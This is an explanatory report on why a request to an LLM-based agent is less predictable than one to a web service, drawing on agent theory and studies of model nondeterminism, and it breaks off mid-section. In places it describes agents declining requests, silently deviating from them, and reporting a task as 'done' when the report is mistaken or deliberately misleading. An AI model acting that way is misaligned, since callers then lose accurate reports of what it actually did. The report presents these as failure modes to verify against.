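# Why an AI agent's response to another agent's request is harder to predict than a web service's, and what can compensate

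## What changes when the receiver of a request is an agent and not a web service?

Programs often send requests to other programs over a network. An online shop, for example, does this to take a payment, look up a postcode or correct a customer's record. For most of the web's history, the program at the other end has been a web service, which has a published interface with fixed operations, inputs, outputs and error codes. Increasingly it is an autonomous agent, usually a large language model with access to software tools, which reads the request, works out what would satisfy it and chooses its own steps. In this report, the caller is the program or agent that sends the request, and the receiver is the agent that gets it.

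The difference matters most to whoever writes the calling program, because they must decide in advance how it will handle each possible reply. For a web service, they can work from the list of replies the provider publishes, but no one can publish a complete list for an agent that answers in its own words.

### How a web service call works

*Agents are not tools*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives the example of the request "update the user's address to X", which looks like a very simple instruction.

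A web service's developers publish a description of its interface long before any request arrives. The definition in *Web Services Architecture Working Group*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, requires a web service to have an interface described in a format that machines can process, and other systems to interact with the service as that description prescribes. A slide from W3C's Italian office, in *Web Services*, distinguishes the contract for the mechanics of the exchange, which software can read, from the contract for its purpose and consequences, which people have to agree on themselves.

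Requests to update user records can follow SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), an internet standard described in Hunt's (2015) *SCIM Protocol Specification*. The standard fixes the form of the input. According to Ping Identity's developer guide *Update replace one or more user attributes*, the input must be an object (a set of named fields) if the path selects a whole work address, and a string of text if it selects only one part of the address.

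*Benchmarking Web API Quality* (Bermbach and Wittern, 2019) describes what happens next in a call to a web API, the interface a service offers to programmers. The calling machine looks up the server's numerical address and opens a connection. If the connection is secure, the server proves its identity with a certificate and the two machines agree on an encryption key. The caller then sends a method, such as GET to read a record or PATCH to change part of one, along with the record's location and any new data. The server does the work or fails to, and returns a status code.

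Status codes are three-digit numbers from 100 to 599, according to the passage of the HTTP standard in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, and the first digit gives the general type of response. In IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, codes in the 100s report progress, those in the 200s mean success, those in the 300s redirect the caller, those in the 400s mean that the request is faulty or that the server cannot fulfil it, and those in the 500s mean that the server failed on an apparently valid request. For SCIM, Hunt lists only eleven codes for requests that do not simply succeed, ten of which can follow a PATCH, and adds ten keywords that explain a code 400. A programmer can write a branch for each code that a service documents. Oracle's *Patch User* gives just six for changing a user's record: 200 for success, 400 for a malformed request, 401 for missing or invalid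 credentials, 403 for an operation the caller may not perform, 404 for a user who does not exist, and 412 for a record that has changed in the meantime.

Sometimes the server doesn't reply, so the caller sets a timeout, a limit on how long it will wait. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) suggests five seconds for ordinary calls. After a timeout, the caller can't tell whether the server changed the address before the connection broke. Repeating the request is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Charging a credit card is not idempotent, because repeating the request can charge the card twice. Jena, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists GET, PUT (replace a record) and DELETE among the idempotent methods. A PATCH request isn't guaranteed to be idempotent, but one that sets an address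 to X is, since setting it twice still leaves it at X.

Commercial providers often add a service-level agreement, a promise about measurable qualities such as the share of time the service will be up. When a program depends on several services, these shares multiply. Nordic APIs gives the example of a program that depends on five services, each up 99.9% of the time. All five are up together only 99.5% of the time, so at least one is down for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for a single service.

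### Web services also fail and refuse

APIs are less deterministic than Google's *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents* claims when it contrasts them with agents: "APIs are rigid and deterministic; agents are fluid and autonomous." The post marks the first anniversary of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets one agent delegate tasks to another.

Bermbach and Wittern called endpoints of well-known APIs from seven regions every five minutes for three months, once in 2015 and again in 2018. In 2018 the endpoints replied with a standard status code 99.94% of the time over plain connections and 99.93% over secure ones. Between 13% and 20% of that year's failed requests produced no code. Response times also varied widely. Most calls from Ireland to one API took 30 to 150 milliseconds, but a large share took 400 to 1,500. Four of the fourteen plain endpoints from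 the first run had disappeared by the start of the 2018 run.

More recent figures look similar. Nordic APIs reported a median of roughly 90 minutes to resolve an incident across more than 215 services between October 2025 and February 2026. The payment company Stripe was up an estimated 99.99% of the time and OpenAI about 99.76%. These estimates are based on the providers' own status pages, so they probably miss some problems.

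In *The Tale of Errors in Microservices*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the small services that make up Uber's software. About 0.65% of the user-facing requests they sampled failed. Another 29% or so succeeded even though at least one internal call returned an error, and the remaining 70% ran without any errors. In their example of a request that succeeds despite an error, a program looks for a user in the American database, gets an error, then looks in the European one and finds the record. The error does no lasting harm because a programmer foresaw it and wrote the next step.

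Web services also refuse requests. Providers cut off clients whose use passes a threshold (a rate limit) and deny access to clients without permission. SCIM has a keyword, "tooMany", for a search that would return more results than the server is "willing" to process. The service's operators set that limit beforehand, although "willing" suggests a choice.

Published interfaces also leave gaps. In *Patch request in SCIM with Azure AD*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Patecki (2020) asked how a service should handle a new work address for a user with no address on record, and whether it should create one. The standard had left the developer unsure. But a developer makes that choice once, in code, and the service then treats later callers the same way.

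So a web service can be predictable even if it sometimes fails. Predictability here means how well a caller can forecast the distribution of outcomes for a given request. If p(o | r) is the actual probability of outcome o after request r, and q(o | r) is the caller's forecast of it, then the request is more predictable the closer q is to p across all outcomes. Reliability is the probability of the outcome the caller wanted. A service that answers every address update with code 403 is perfectly predictable but completely unreliable. Uber's engineers cannot tell which request will fail next, but they can expect about 65 failures in 10,000 requests, and the failures have error names, such as "invalid argument", that their programs can act on.

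### What makes a receiver an agent

*Web Services from an Agent Perspective* (Payne, 2008) compared agents with web services long before language models, using five traits of agents that Nicholas Jennings had proposed. Agents solve problems within clear boundaries, take initiative, pursue objectives, sense and act on an environment, and are autonomous, meaning they control their own internal state and behaviour. Autonomy is the trait that makes things difficult for a caller. Designers typically build an agent to maximise some measure of utility, so it can weigh a task's benefits against its drawbacks. Payne observed that an agent might not perform a task if it gains nothing from it, while a web service will generally carry out the equivalent request.

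Huhns (2006), in *A Research Agenda for Agent-Based Service-Oriented Architectures*, had drawn a similar contrast. Web services are passive until someone invokes them. An agent's autonomy is social, in that it takes account of other agents and cooperates with them, yet acts independently in certain circumstances. Huhns also noted that an agent has to give up some autonomy to coordinate with others.

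Agents of that period relied on hand-crafted knowledge. *Agentic Services Computing* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to language models. The caller of a classical service selects an operation and supplies fixed inputs, and the service follows a specification that developers completed at design time. An agent instead receives an intended outcome, which it has to interpret, break into steps and judge complete while it is running. This changes when one of the W3C's two contracts is settled, the one covering the purpose and consequences of an exchange. People used to agree on it before the programs interacted, but part of it now depends on how the receiving agent interprets the wording of a request.

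An agent is a program that pursues goals and controls its own behaviour. Discretion is the receiver's freedom to choose whether and how to act on a request. Words like "choose" are shorthand. Payne describes such mental vocabulary as programming abstractions, and a caller faces the same practical problem whether or not the receiver has anything like a mind.

A receiver can use its discretion to decline, deviate or reinterpret. It declines when it does not take on the request, whether it says so or stays silent. It deviates when it accepts the request and then does something other than what was agreed. For example, it might confirm the change of address but then file X as a second address and leave the old one in use. It reinterprets when it acts on a meaning the caller did not intend, such as changing the billing address when the caller meant the delivery address.

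These responses involve a choice, unlike a crash or a lost network message. Retrying is a sensible remedy for a crash or a lost message, but a receiver that declined for a reason will often refuse again. The caller may be unable to tell these cases apart, because a silent decline and a crash both end in a timeout, and a deviation or a reinterpretation can look exactly like success.

Behaviour distinguishes an agent from a web service, whatever technology lies underneath. Payne conceded that developers can build agents out of web service technology. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, likewise draw the boundary by the interaction rather than the code behind the endpoint, and accept that developers may offer an agent's simpler skills as ordinary tools. If a language model sits behind a fixed form and can return only one of five labels or an error, its caller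 faces much the same list of possible outcomes as with a web service.

### The same address update, sent to an agent

*Agents are not tools* uses the word "tool" for a unit of action that works like a web service operation: the caller makes a request, and the work ends in completion or an error. Even a job that runs for hours fits this pattern, since the caller gets a reference to the job and can check on it. An agent asked to update an address to X could instead write back about what it needs. The post gives three circumstances in which this might happen: the agent's system tracks only email addresses and X is a street address, the system requires proof of address before any change, or every account with an address must also have a phone number and this one has none.

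The table sets these outcomes beside the nearest thing a SCIM service could return.

| Situation | Web service | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stands in the way | Success code | Message that reports the change |
| X is a street address and the system holds only email addresses | Code 400, "invalidValue"; the request is over | Asks for an email address; the request stays open |
| The system demands proof of address | A refusal such as 403; the request is over | Sends the user to a verification page and waits |
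| The account lacks a phone number | Code 400, "invalidValue"; the request is over | Asks for the number; the request stays open |
| The user never verifies the address | Does not arise, because the request has already ended | The update never finishes |
| No reply | Timeout | Timeout, which may hide a decline |

Web services run into the same obstacles, as the middle column shows. For example, SCIM's keyword "invalidValue" covers both a missing required value and a value of the wrong kind. But a web service has finished with the request once it returns an error, so the caller corrects its data and makes a new request. When an agent asks a question, the original request stays open, possibly with some of the work done, and the caller has to get information and send it back. If the user ignores the verification page, the update hangs indefinitely and no error code shows where it failed.

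The post describes this difference mathematically. A tool is a function f that maps an input x from a set of valid inputs D to an output y in a set of valid outputs R. An input outside D or a result outside R is an error, so the caller can count on getting either a member of R or an error. With an agent, the post argues, both sets are "effectively unbounded", and y may be only an intermediate message that the caller must interpret and answer before the work can continue. A tool is then a special case of an agent, one whose action always finishes or fails and never pauses.

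The content of replies is "effectively unbounded", but most replies fall into a few kinds. Most answers to the address request will report success, refuse, ask a question or propose an alternative. A programmer can prepare for each of these, and A2A has named task states for several of them, but nobody can list beforehand what a question will ask for. Even if a calling program has a branch for "the receiver needs more information", a person or another language model still has to read the message, see that it concerns a phone number, and find one. Requests are also hard to check in advance. A program can test a SCIM request against the published format before sending it, but no format exists for testing how a receiver will interpret an English sentence.

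Both weaknesses make the caller's forecast less reliable. The caller has to reserve some probability in q for outcomes that nobody has thought of. Even the probabilities of familiar outcomes depend on facts the caller may not see, such as whether the account has a phone number, and on how the language model's behavior varies from one run to the next. Uptime figures help little, because an agent's endpoint could be up 99.99% of the time, reply within a second, and still complete only half of the address updates it receives.

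Callers accept this because some problems are not fully specified at the start. The post's larger example is a traveller who wants five days in London in July for under $4,000. A planning agent and separate agents for flights, hotels and cars have to discover the remaining constraints by asking which part of London and which class of seat the traveller wants, and whether they need a car. A fixed form would have to include all of those questions in advance.

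To explain the drawback, the post compares calling an agent to GOTO, an instruction that makes a program jump to another point in its code. Programs full of GOTOs were hard to follow and debug, and programmers learned to confine such jumps to a few constructs, like breaking out of a loop. After a call to an agent, control similarly leaves the expected path, may pass to yet another agent, and may never return. The post advises confining that freedom to the boundary between agents and keeping everything below it, such as searches and bookings, in structured tools. The advice is sound, but the comparison is, if anything, too mild, because a reader can find an ordinary GOTO's destination in the program's text, while the caller's code doesn't show where a receiving agent will go.

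## Why can a request to an autonomous agent not guarantee its effect?

A caller controls only the content and timing of its request, and the receiver determines what happens next. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact, worked out the consequences in the 1990s and 2000s. They had much simpler agents in mind than today's language models, but most of their reasoning doesn't depend on how the receiver works internally.

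### Objects and agents

Programmers build much ordinary software from objects, which bundle data with the procedures, called methods, that work on it. A customer record, for example, might be an object with a method named setAddress.

Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* compares objects with agents by what each controls. An object controls its data, which the programmer can mark as private, but not its behaviour. Once the programmer makes a method such as setAddress public, any other object can run it at any time. If agent j wants agent i to do something, however, i decides whether to do it. The chapter repeats a slogan for this difference, "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money," and describes agents as "requesting" actions from one another where objects "invoke" methods.

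Ownership is as much a reason as technology. One team usually designs all the objects in a system, so it can assume that they serve a common goal. Agents from different organisations may not share one. For example, a shop's ordering agent and a courier's delivery agent work for different companies, and a late change of address that helps the shop may cost the courier money.

Wooldridge conceded that a programmer could write the setAddress method to check first whether it should run. The standard object model doesn't include such a check.

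The chapter also represents uncertain effects with a function, env, which takes the current state of the world and an action and gives the set of states that could result. An environment is deterministic if that set always has exactly one member, but most environments are not deterministic. Switching on the heating, for example, won't warm a room whose door is open. From the caller's side, the receiver is part of the environment, so sending a request is an action with several possible results: the address changes, it stays the same, or the receiver asks a question. The request guarantees the change only if the address has changed in every possible result. Web services can't guarantee this either, because servers crash, but with an agent the result also depends on a decision that the caller doesn't make.

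### D'Inverno and Luck's criticisms

*Understanding Autonomous Interaction* (d'Inverno and Luck, 1996) gives the fullest early argument that no request to an autonomous agent can guarantee its effect. It begins with faults in the models of the time, three of which matter most to a caller.

Many models assumed that agents were benevolent, so when one agent broadcast a goal, any competent agent adopted it. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, defined benevolence as the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that each will therefore always try to do what another asks. D'Inverno and Luck rejected this assumption for autonomous agents, which in their view cooperate only when each side sees an advantage.

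Planning programs also wrongly assumed that a message's effects were guaranteed. They treated a message like any other action, with preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. But a message's preconditions describe what the sender knows, and its effects are changes in the receiver, which the sender can't inspect. The sender has to discover those effects by watching what the receiver does later.

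The models also assumed that a receiver could recognise the sender's intention from the words alone, but people often mean something other than what they literally say, and sometimes the opposite. "Use my office from now on" could refer to parcels, invoices or both, and a receiver that picks the wrong one has reinterpreted the request.

D'Inverno and Luck also criticised designers for giving agents their goals, arguing that an autonomous agent should generate its own. They objected to modelling a message through beliefs that the sender and receiver supposedly shared, and argued that a model should follow the message's effect on a single agent, such as the one that starts the interaction.

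They condensed all this into five claims:

- An agent is not truly autonomous if its goals come from outside.
- An agent adopts a goal, and so takes part in an interaction, only if this is to its advantage.
- Nobody can guarantee the effects of an interaction.
- An agent cannot always recognise the intentions of others.
- An agent can know only about itself.

These claims are premises that d'Inverno and Luck argued for informally. They then wrote a model in Z, a language for specifying software, to fit these premises, but ran no experiments. Their claim that no agent can be certain of the effects of any action is very broad, since it is equally true of a robot arm or a call to a web service. The claims about advantage and intention are more useful to a caller, because they identify two specific ways a request can fail: the receiver declines it or reinterprets it.

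### A request as an experiment

Their alternative was to treat every interaction as an experiment. The caller predicts what its request will achieve, sends the request, and compares the prediction with what it observes. In their example, the caller asks for the time, and its model of the receiver then either records that the receiver is telling the time or does not. As a clearer example, a shop's agent might ask a courier's agent to update a customer's address to X.

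1. The shop's agent picks a goal. In the model, an agent has motivations and a store of known goals, and it selects the goals that contribute most to the motivations. Here the motivation is that parcels arrive, and the goal is that the courier has address X on file.
2. It chooses a message and predicts how the world will look afterwards. The prediction must include at least part of the goal. In this case, the courier's record will show X.
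3. It sends the message and observes what follows. The courier's agent replies that it has made the change.
4. It judges whether the evidence is good enough to use. The reply could be mistaken, or even deliberately misleading. How strict to be depends on what is at stake: d'Inverno and Luck contrasted a patient's medical details, where a small error could cost a life, with neighbours chatting about the weather. For a catalogue, the shop might accept the courier's word. For a passport, it should look up the record itself.
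5. If it accepts the evidence, it compares the evidence with the prediction. Suppose the record shows X as a second address, with the old one still in use. The prediction has failed, so the shop's agent revises its model of the courier's agent, perhaps to note that "update" there means "add".

A programmer used to web services is most likely to leave out the fourth step. Unlike a web service's success code, an agent's "done" is only one more piece of evidence that the task was completed, and it comes from the program whose behaviour is in doubt.

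D'Inverno and Luck didn't specify the function that revises the caller's model, and they used no probabilities, so a programmer can't learn from their work how many failures should change the caller's opinion of a receiver.

### Speech acts and the "rational effect"

The models that d'Inverno and Luck criticised came from speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle set out in books of 1962 and 1969. The theory starts from the idea that people do things by speaking. When someone says "please close the window", making the request is the illocutionary act. If the hearer then closes the window, that is the perlocutionary effect. The speaker has made the request once the hearer understands it, but whether the window gets closed depends on the hearer.

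This distinction became part of a technical standard. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body for agent software, published a library of message types with formal definitions. FIPA (2002) defined a request from agent i to agent j to perform action a as follows:

```
<i, request (j, a)>
  FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  RE: Done(a)
```

FP stands for feasibility preconditions, which must hold before i can sensibly send the request. B_i means "i believes" and I_j means "j intends". The first condition covers whatever a requires of i's state of mind. The second is that i believes j is the one who would perform a. The third is that i doesn't already believe j intends to do a, because if i did, the request would be pointless. RE is the rational effect, the outcome an agent sends the message to achieve, which here is that a has been done. In a footnote,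 FIPA equated the rational effect with the perlocutionary effect.

All three preconditions concern the caller, while the rational effect depends on the receiver. The standard then lists five general properties of messages, but none implies that j has done a whenever i has requested it. For example, an agent that intends to send a message also intends its rational effect, and an agent that observes the message should believe the sender has that intention.

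FIPA used an example of two people to illustrate why a request may not have its intended effect. Harry wants a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. He can assume that Sally knows he wants an answer, but not that she will give one, because she is independent of him and may be busy. Under the FIPA standard, a software agent likewise picks a message for its expected effect but cannot assume that the effect will follow.

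Acceptance doesn't guarantee the action either. FIPA also defined a request-when message, which asks for an action as soon as some condition becomes true. A receiver that agrees to this may later decide it can no longer honour the commitment, and should then send a refusal.

FIPA's definitions use the vocabulary of belief and intention, but they cover even a simple Java program, whose goals and intentions can be implicit in the way its programmer wrote it. The definitions are also hard to enforce. Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, noted that a receiver remains free to act consistently or inconsistently with the message, and that the sender gets no information about whether the intended effect came about. FIPA admitted that it had no way to test whether an agent conforms to the formal model. Such a standard can define what a request means, and its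 companion message sequences can define which replies may follow, but the receiver still decides how to act.

### Promise theory

Mark Burgess came to a similar conclusion from the practical problem of managing large numbers of computers. CFEngine, a program used in data centres since 1993, runs as an autonomous agent on each machine, and promise theory began in 2004 as a way to describe it. *An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation* proposed building management structures out of promises, without a global authority. The rival approach, the logic of obligation, describes what agents must do. Burgess thought obligation was a poor guide to what a system will do, and *A static theory of promises* (2008) gives the example that even soldiers can refuse orders.

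Burgess (2026) states the central rule in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A promise here is an agent's announcement of how it intends to behave. It is neither a guarantee nor an obligation, according to *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), and it may turn out to be inaccurate.

To cooperate, one agent must promise to offer some behaviour, written +b, and the other must promise to accept it, written −b. One can influence the other only if both keep their promises, and only as far as the offer and the acceptance overlap. Suppose a courier's agent offers to change addresses for domestic customers with a phone number on file, and a shop is ready to use the service for all its customers. The two promises overlap only for the shop's domestic customers with a phone number on file, so the shop can't rely on the service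 for anyone else.

Burgess calls a request that nobody has arranged beforehand an imposition. It is like throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026), the catcher decides the outcome, and may be unable or unwilling to catch. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* treats an imposition as an attempt to induce acceptance by force, while *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) defines it more gently as an invitation to cooperate voluntarily. A caller should expect the same under either definition, because the receiver is equally free to decline.

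So a caller that depends on an outcome should get the receiver's promise and read its conditions before sending the request. "I will change the address if you send proof of residence" is a conditional promise, and it is incomplete until the receiver has also promised to accept the proof. The caller cannot replace either promise by wording its request more forcefully.

Burgess generalises the ball example into the Downstream Principle, which says that the agent on the receiving end makes the final decision. The agent that receives a request decides whether to act on it, and the caller, which receives the resulting service, decides whether to rely on it. Burgess concludes that a caller let down by a provider can blame only its own policy, because it could have planned for the failure or found more than one provider.

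This is too hard on callers, because they often have no alternative. Only the courier can change the courier's records, and a second courier can't help a customer whose parcel is already on the first one's van. Burgess does separate causal responsibility from moral blame, and grants that an agent with no alternative has given up its independence.

The principle is more useful for finding where a request can fail. Burgess applies it to an agent built on a language model. A wrapper program passes text to the model and runs the tools that the model suggests. For the agent to update an address, the wrapper has to accept the request, the model has to accept the wrapper's prompt, the wrapper has to accept the model's suggestion, the database tool has to allow access, and the wrapper has to accept the tool's result. The caller sees only one receiver, but the request can fail at any of these five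 points.

Promise theory assumes that no outside influence can fully determine an agent's behaviour, so its conclusion that a request can't guarantee its effect is nearly true by definition. The theory also draws no sharp line between agents and web services. Burgess counts the functions of a programming interface as promises, and even door handles. Agents and web services differ in how precise their promises can be. Burgess compares a fast food outlet, which works quickly and mechanically from a short menu, with a diner where customers specify their own breakfast. A web service is like the outlet, because its small vocabulary can have exact meanings but can't express much. An agent that takes requests in English can be asked for nearly anything, but it may understand the words differently from the agent that sent them.

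### Does the argument need selfish agents?

D'Inverno and Luck wrote that a truly autonomous agent "will behave only in a selfish way". If their conclusion depended on agents being selfish, it would not apply to a receiving agent built to help whoever asks.

The word "selfish" is part of the problem. D'Inverno and Luck allowed that an agent might adopt a goal that looks altruistic, but held that it would always do so to satisfy a motivation of its own. In that sense, "selfish" means little more than "acting on its own motivations", and an agent with a strong motivation to help others would count as selfish. The premise that agents are selfish is then easy to accept, but it gives no reason to expect a refusal. It would give a reason if "selfish" had its everyday meaning of putting one's own gain first, but then the premise would be false of many agents that people could build.

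Wooldridge described an agent with memory using two functions: next(s, r) updates the agent's internal state s after it perceives r, and action(s) picks what to do in a given state. If r is a request, the receiver's response is action(next(s, r)). The caller chooses r but can't see s, so the request guarantees that the receiver will attempt a particular action only if the formula gives that action for every s the receiver might be in. The guarantee fails if even one possible state leads to a different action. That difference need not come from a motive such as greed, since a fraud warning or a full calendar could also cause it.

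An agent may decline a request even when it wants exactly what the caller wants. For example, a shop's agent asks a bank's agent to update a customer's address to X, and both want the customer's new card to reach the customer. The bank's agent declines because it has a report from that morning that someone has taken over the customer's email account, so a card sent to X might go to a thief. The shop's agent would probably have done the same with that information.

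This example shows a flaw in the definition of benevolence that Wooldridge and Jennings recorded. In that definition, "every agent will therefore always try to do what is asked of it" follows from "agents have no conflicting goals". But it follows only if both agents also agree on what would serve the goal. When they have different information, the receiver may have to choose between doing what the caller asked and getting the caller what it wants.

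Even strict obedience wouldn't guarantee the effect of a request, because a benevolent agent is defined only as one that will try to comply. An agent can also refuse without being selfish. In FIPA's example, an agent refuses to reserve an airline ticket because the account has insufficient funds. Burgess adds that agents can misunderstand each other, so an error can occur even when all of them act in good faith. Promise theory reaches the same result as d'Inverno and Luck without making assumptions about motive.

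Wooldridge and Jennings also quote Yoav Shoham's example of near-perfect obedience, a light switch described as a "very cooperative" agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. The description is consistent but adds nothing, because everyone already knows how a switch works. A switch is dependable because it has no information of its own that could count against the request.

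The receiver's motive still matters when a caller decides what to do after a refusal. A receiver that declined because the job didn't pay enough may accept a better offer. If it declined because of a fraud report, more money shouldn't change its decision, but evidence that the customer really has moved might.

A request to an agent can't guarantee its effect because the caller can't see the agent's instructions. Most current agents get those instructions from developers and operators, so few would qualify as autonomous if that meant generating their own goals. The argument doesn't depend on that definition either.

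### Can a method call leave the receiver free?

Researchers have generally insisted that agents exchange messages, on the grounds that a method call would force the receiver to act. In *Method Calls Not Considered Harmful for Agent Interactions*, Braubach and Pokahr argued for allowing method calls. They said that messages make programmers send requests, wait for replies and match them by hand, which invites errors. Methods have named inputs and outputs, and most developers already know how to use them.

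The agent platform Jadex puts a series of filters between a call and the agent that receives it. The caller interacts only with a stand-in that the platform generates. One filter moves the call into the receiver's queue, so that two programs never change the same data at once. Another can let the receiver reason about the call and then accept, delay or reject it. Meanwhile, the caller holds a "future", a placeholder that will eventually contain either a result or an error.

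The design was tested on a program that draws fractals, in which a generator agent divides an image into areas and passes them to calculator agents. A busy calculator can refuse a new area, and the generator then immediately receives an exception, an error that interrupts the program's normal flow.

Braubach and Pokahr used two formulas to specify that calling a method in this way need not lead to the action the caller wanted, but must lead to a result or a failure response within some time limit. D'Inverno and Luck also concluded that the wanted action need not follow. The objection therefore refutes the view that agents must communicate by messages, but not the argument that a request cannot guarantee its effect. The objection is also consistent with Wooldridge's concession that a method can contain its own decision.

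The second half helps the caller because a program can distinguish an explicit refusal from silence and have a branch for it. This makes the receiver more predictable, though not more reliable. But the promised response may be a timeout that the platform produces when the network fails, which is as ambiguous as any other timeout. A result of the right type may also hide a deviation from the request.

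Braubach and Pokahr recommended method calls as a supplement to messages and accepted that some complex interactions don't fit them. Method calls suit their fractal example because the task is narrow and the receiver has only one reason to refuse. Even there, a caller can't tell from the method's name, inputs and outputs how the receiver decides. Braubach and Pokahr describe a calculator that accepts work when it is idle, but their printed code copies the answer of a function called isBusy straight into the variable that means "accept", which would make the calculator take on new work only when it was already busy.

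## Why does the same agent answer the same request differently?

In Wooldridge's notation, a receiver's response depends on an internal state that the caller can't see. When the receiver runs on a language model, researchers can describe fairly precisely what that state contains and where chance comes in. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists five parts of the state: the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment, such as the time and the contents of databases. In each round, the agent's software turns this state into text for the model, interprets the model's output as an action, carries it out, and adds the result to the state.

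A courier's agent might change a customer's address on Monday and decline to make a similar change on Tuesday. Either its state has changed, or the same state has produced a different output by chance. The caller can, at least in principle, find out about a change in state and respond to it, but it can only allow for random variation.

### Sampling and server load

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

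```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often lower-scoring tokens are chosen. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose the courier's agent is starting its reply and the only likely first tokens are "Done", with a score of 2, and "Which", with a score of 1. It writes "Done" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and otherwise sends the caller a question starting with "Which".

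Each token influences the ones after it, so small differences grow. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. With one model at its usual temperature, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens matched before one agent wrote that it would search for a specific piece of code and the other wrote that it would check the source code. The first agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

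That pair ran at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so chance should play no part. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, explains why the output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions can change with the size of the batch. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens have almost the same score, that can change which one the model picks.

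Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

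Server load can change an agent's decisions as well as harmless details of wording, such as how it describes a birthplace. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when experiments on refusals were repeated at temperature zero, only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly, and the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's answers, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

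A caller can't remove this variation by fixing the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent a provider the same request and seed 50 times. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 replies were exactly right.

Some models are more consistent than others. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. But that 93% includes the 28% of tasks that Sonnet failed every time.

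Removing the randomness doesn't always help either. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran three smaller models at temperature zero with the same kind of fix for batch size. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Even then, the agents solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, because a real desktop varies slightly from run to run. Purely cosmetic changes to the desktop cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time from 61.2% to 55.7%.

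### Ambiguous requests

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also measured how much an agent's success depends on the wording of the task. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. So on about 42% of tasks, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Some of those tasks had instructions with more than one reasonable reading, but only one counted as success. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria explicit, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. These gains are probably the most a caller could get from clearer wording, because the researchers took the criteria from the program that graded the tasks, and most callers don't have such an exact account of what they want.

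Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, isolated the model's contribution to the variation by using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each did 19 tasks ten times. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the inputs that an agent gave its tools in different runs had an average similarity of 0.72 for the clear tasks and 0.52 for the vague ones.

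On a common scale, ambiguity and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% or 9% of the variation in inputs. Yagubyan concludes that ambiguity matters more, but that comparison uses two different measures of effect size. A caller can still do more about ambiguity, because it can rewrite a request but usually can't choose the receiver's model. Much of the variation was harmless, since agents that varied their inputs were no more likely to fail. But agents that varied in which tools they used were right 61% of the time, compared with 90% for those that used tools more consistently.

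An agent's responses probably vary more when the request is ambiguous. A model that reads "use my office from now on" may give nearly equal scores to the delivery address and the billing address, so a random draw or a rounding error can determine which one it picks. When the request is clear, one interpretation scores much higher than the others, and noise rarely changes the result.

Even with clear instructions, an agent can plan the same task in different ways. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents advice drawn from their earlier attempts at the same tasks, whose instructions had already been clarified. After two rounds, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude.

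### Instructions, memory and the owner's interests

The model reads more than the caller's message, because the receiving agent's owner usually adds instructions that the caller can't see. For example, a courier company may tell its agent to refuse address changes once a parcel is on the van, because a detour costs money. The agent would then accept a request at eight in the morning, before the parcel is loaded, and refuse the same request at noon.

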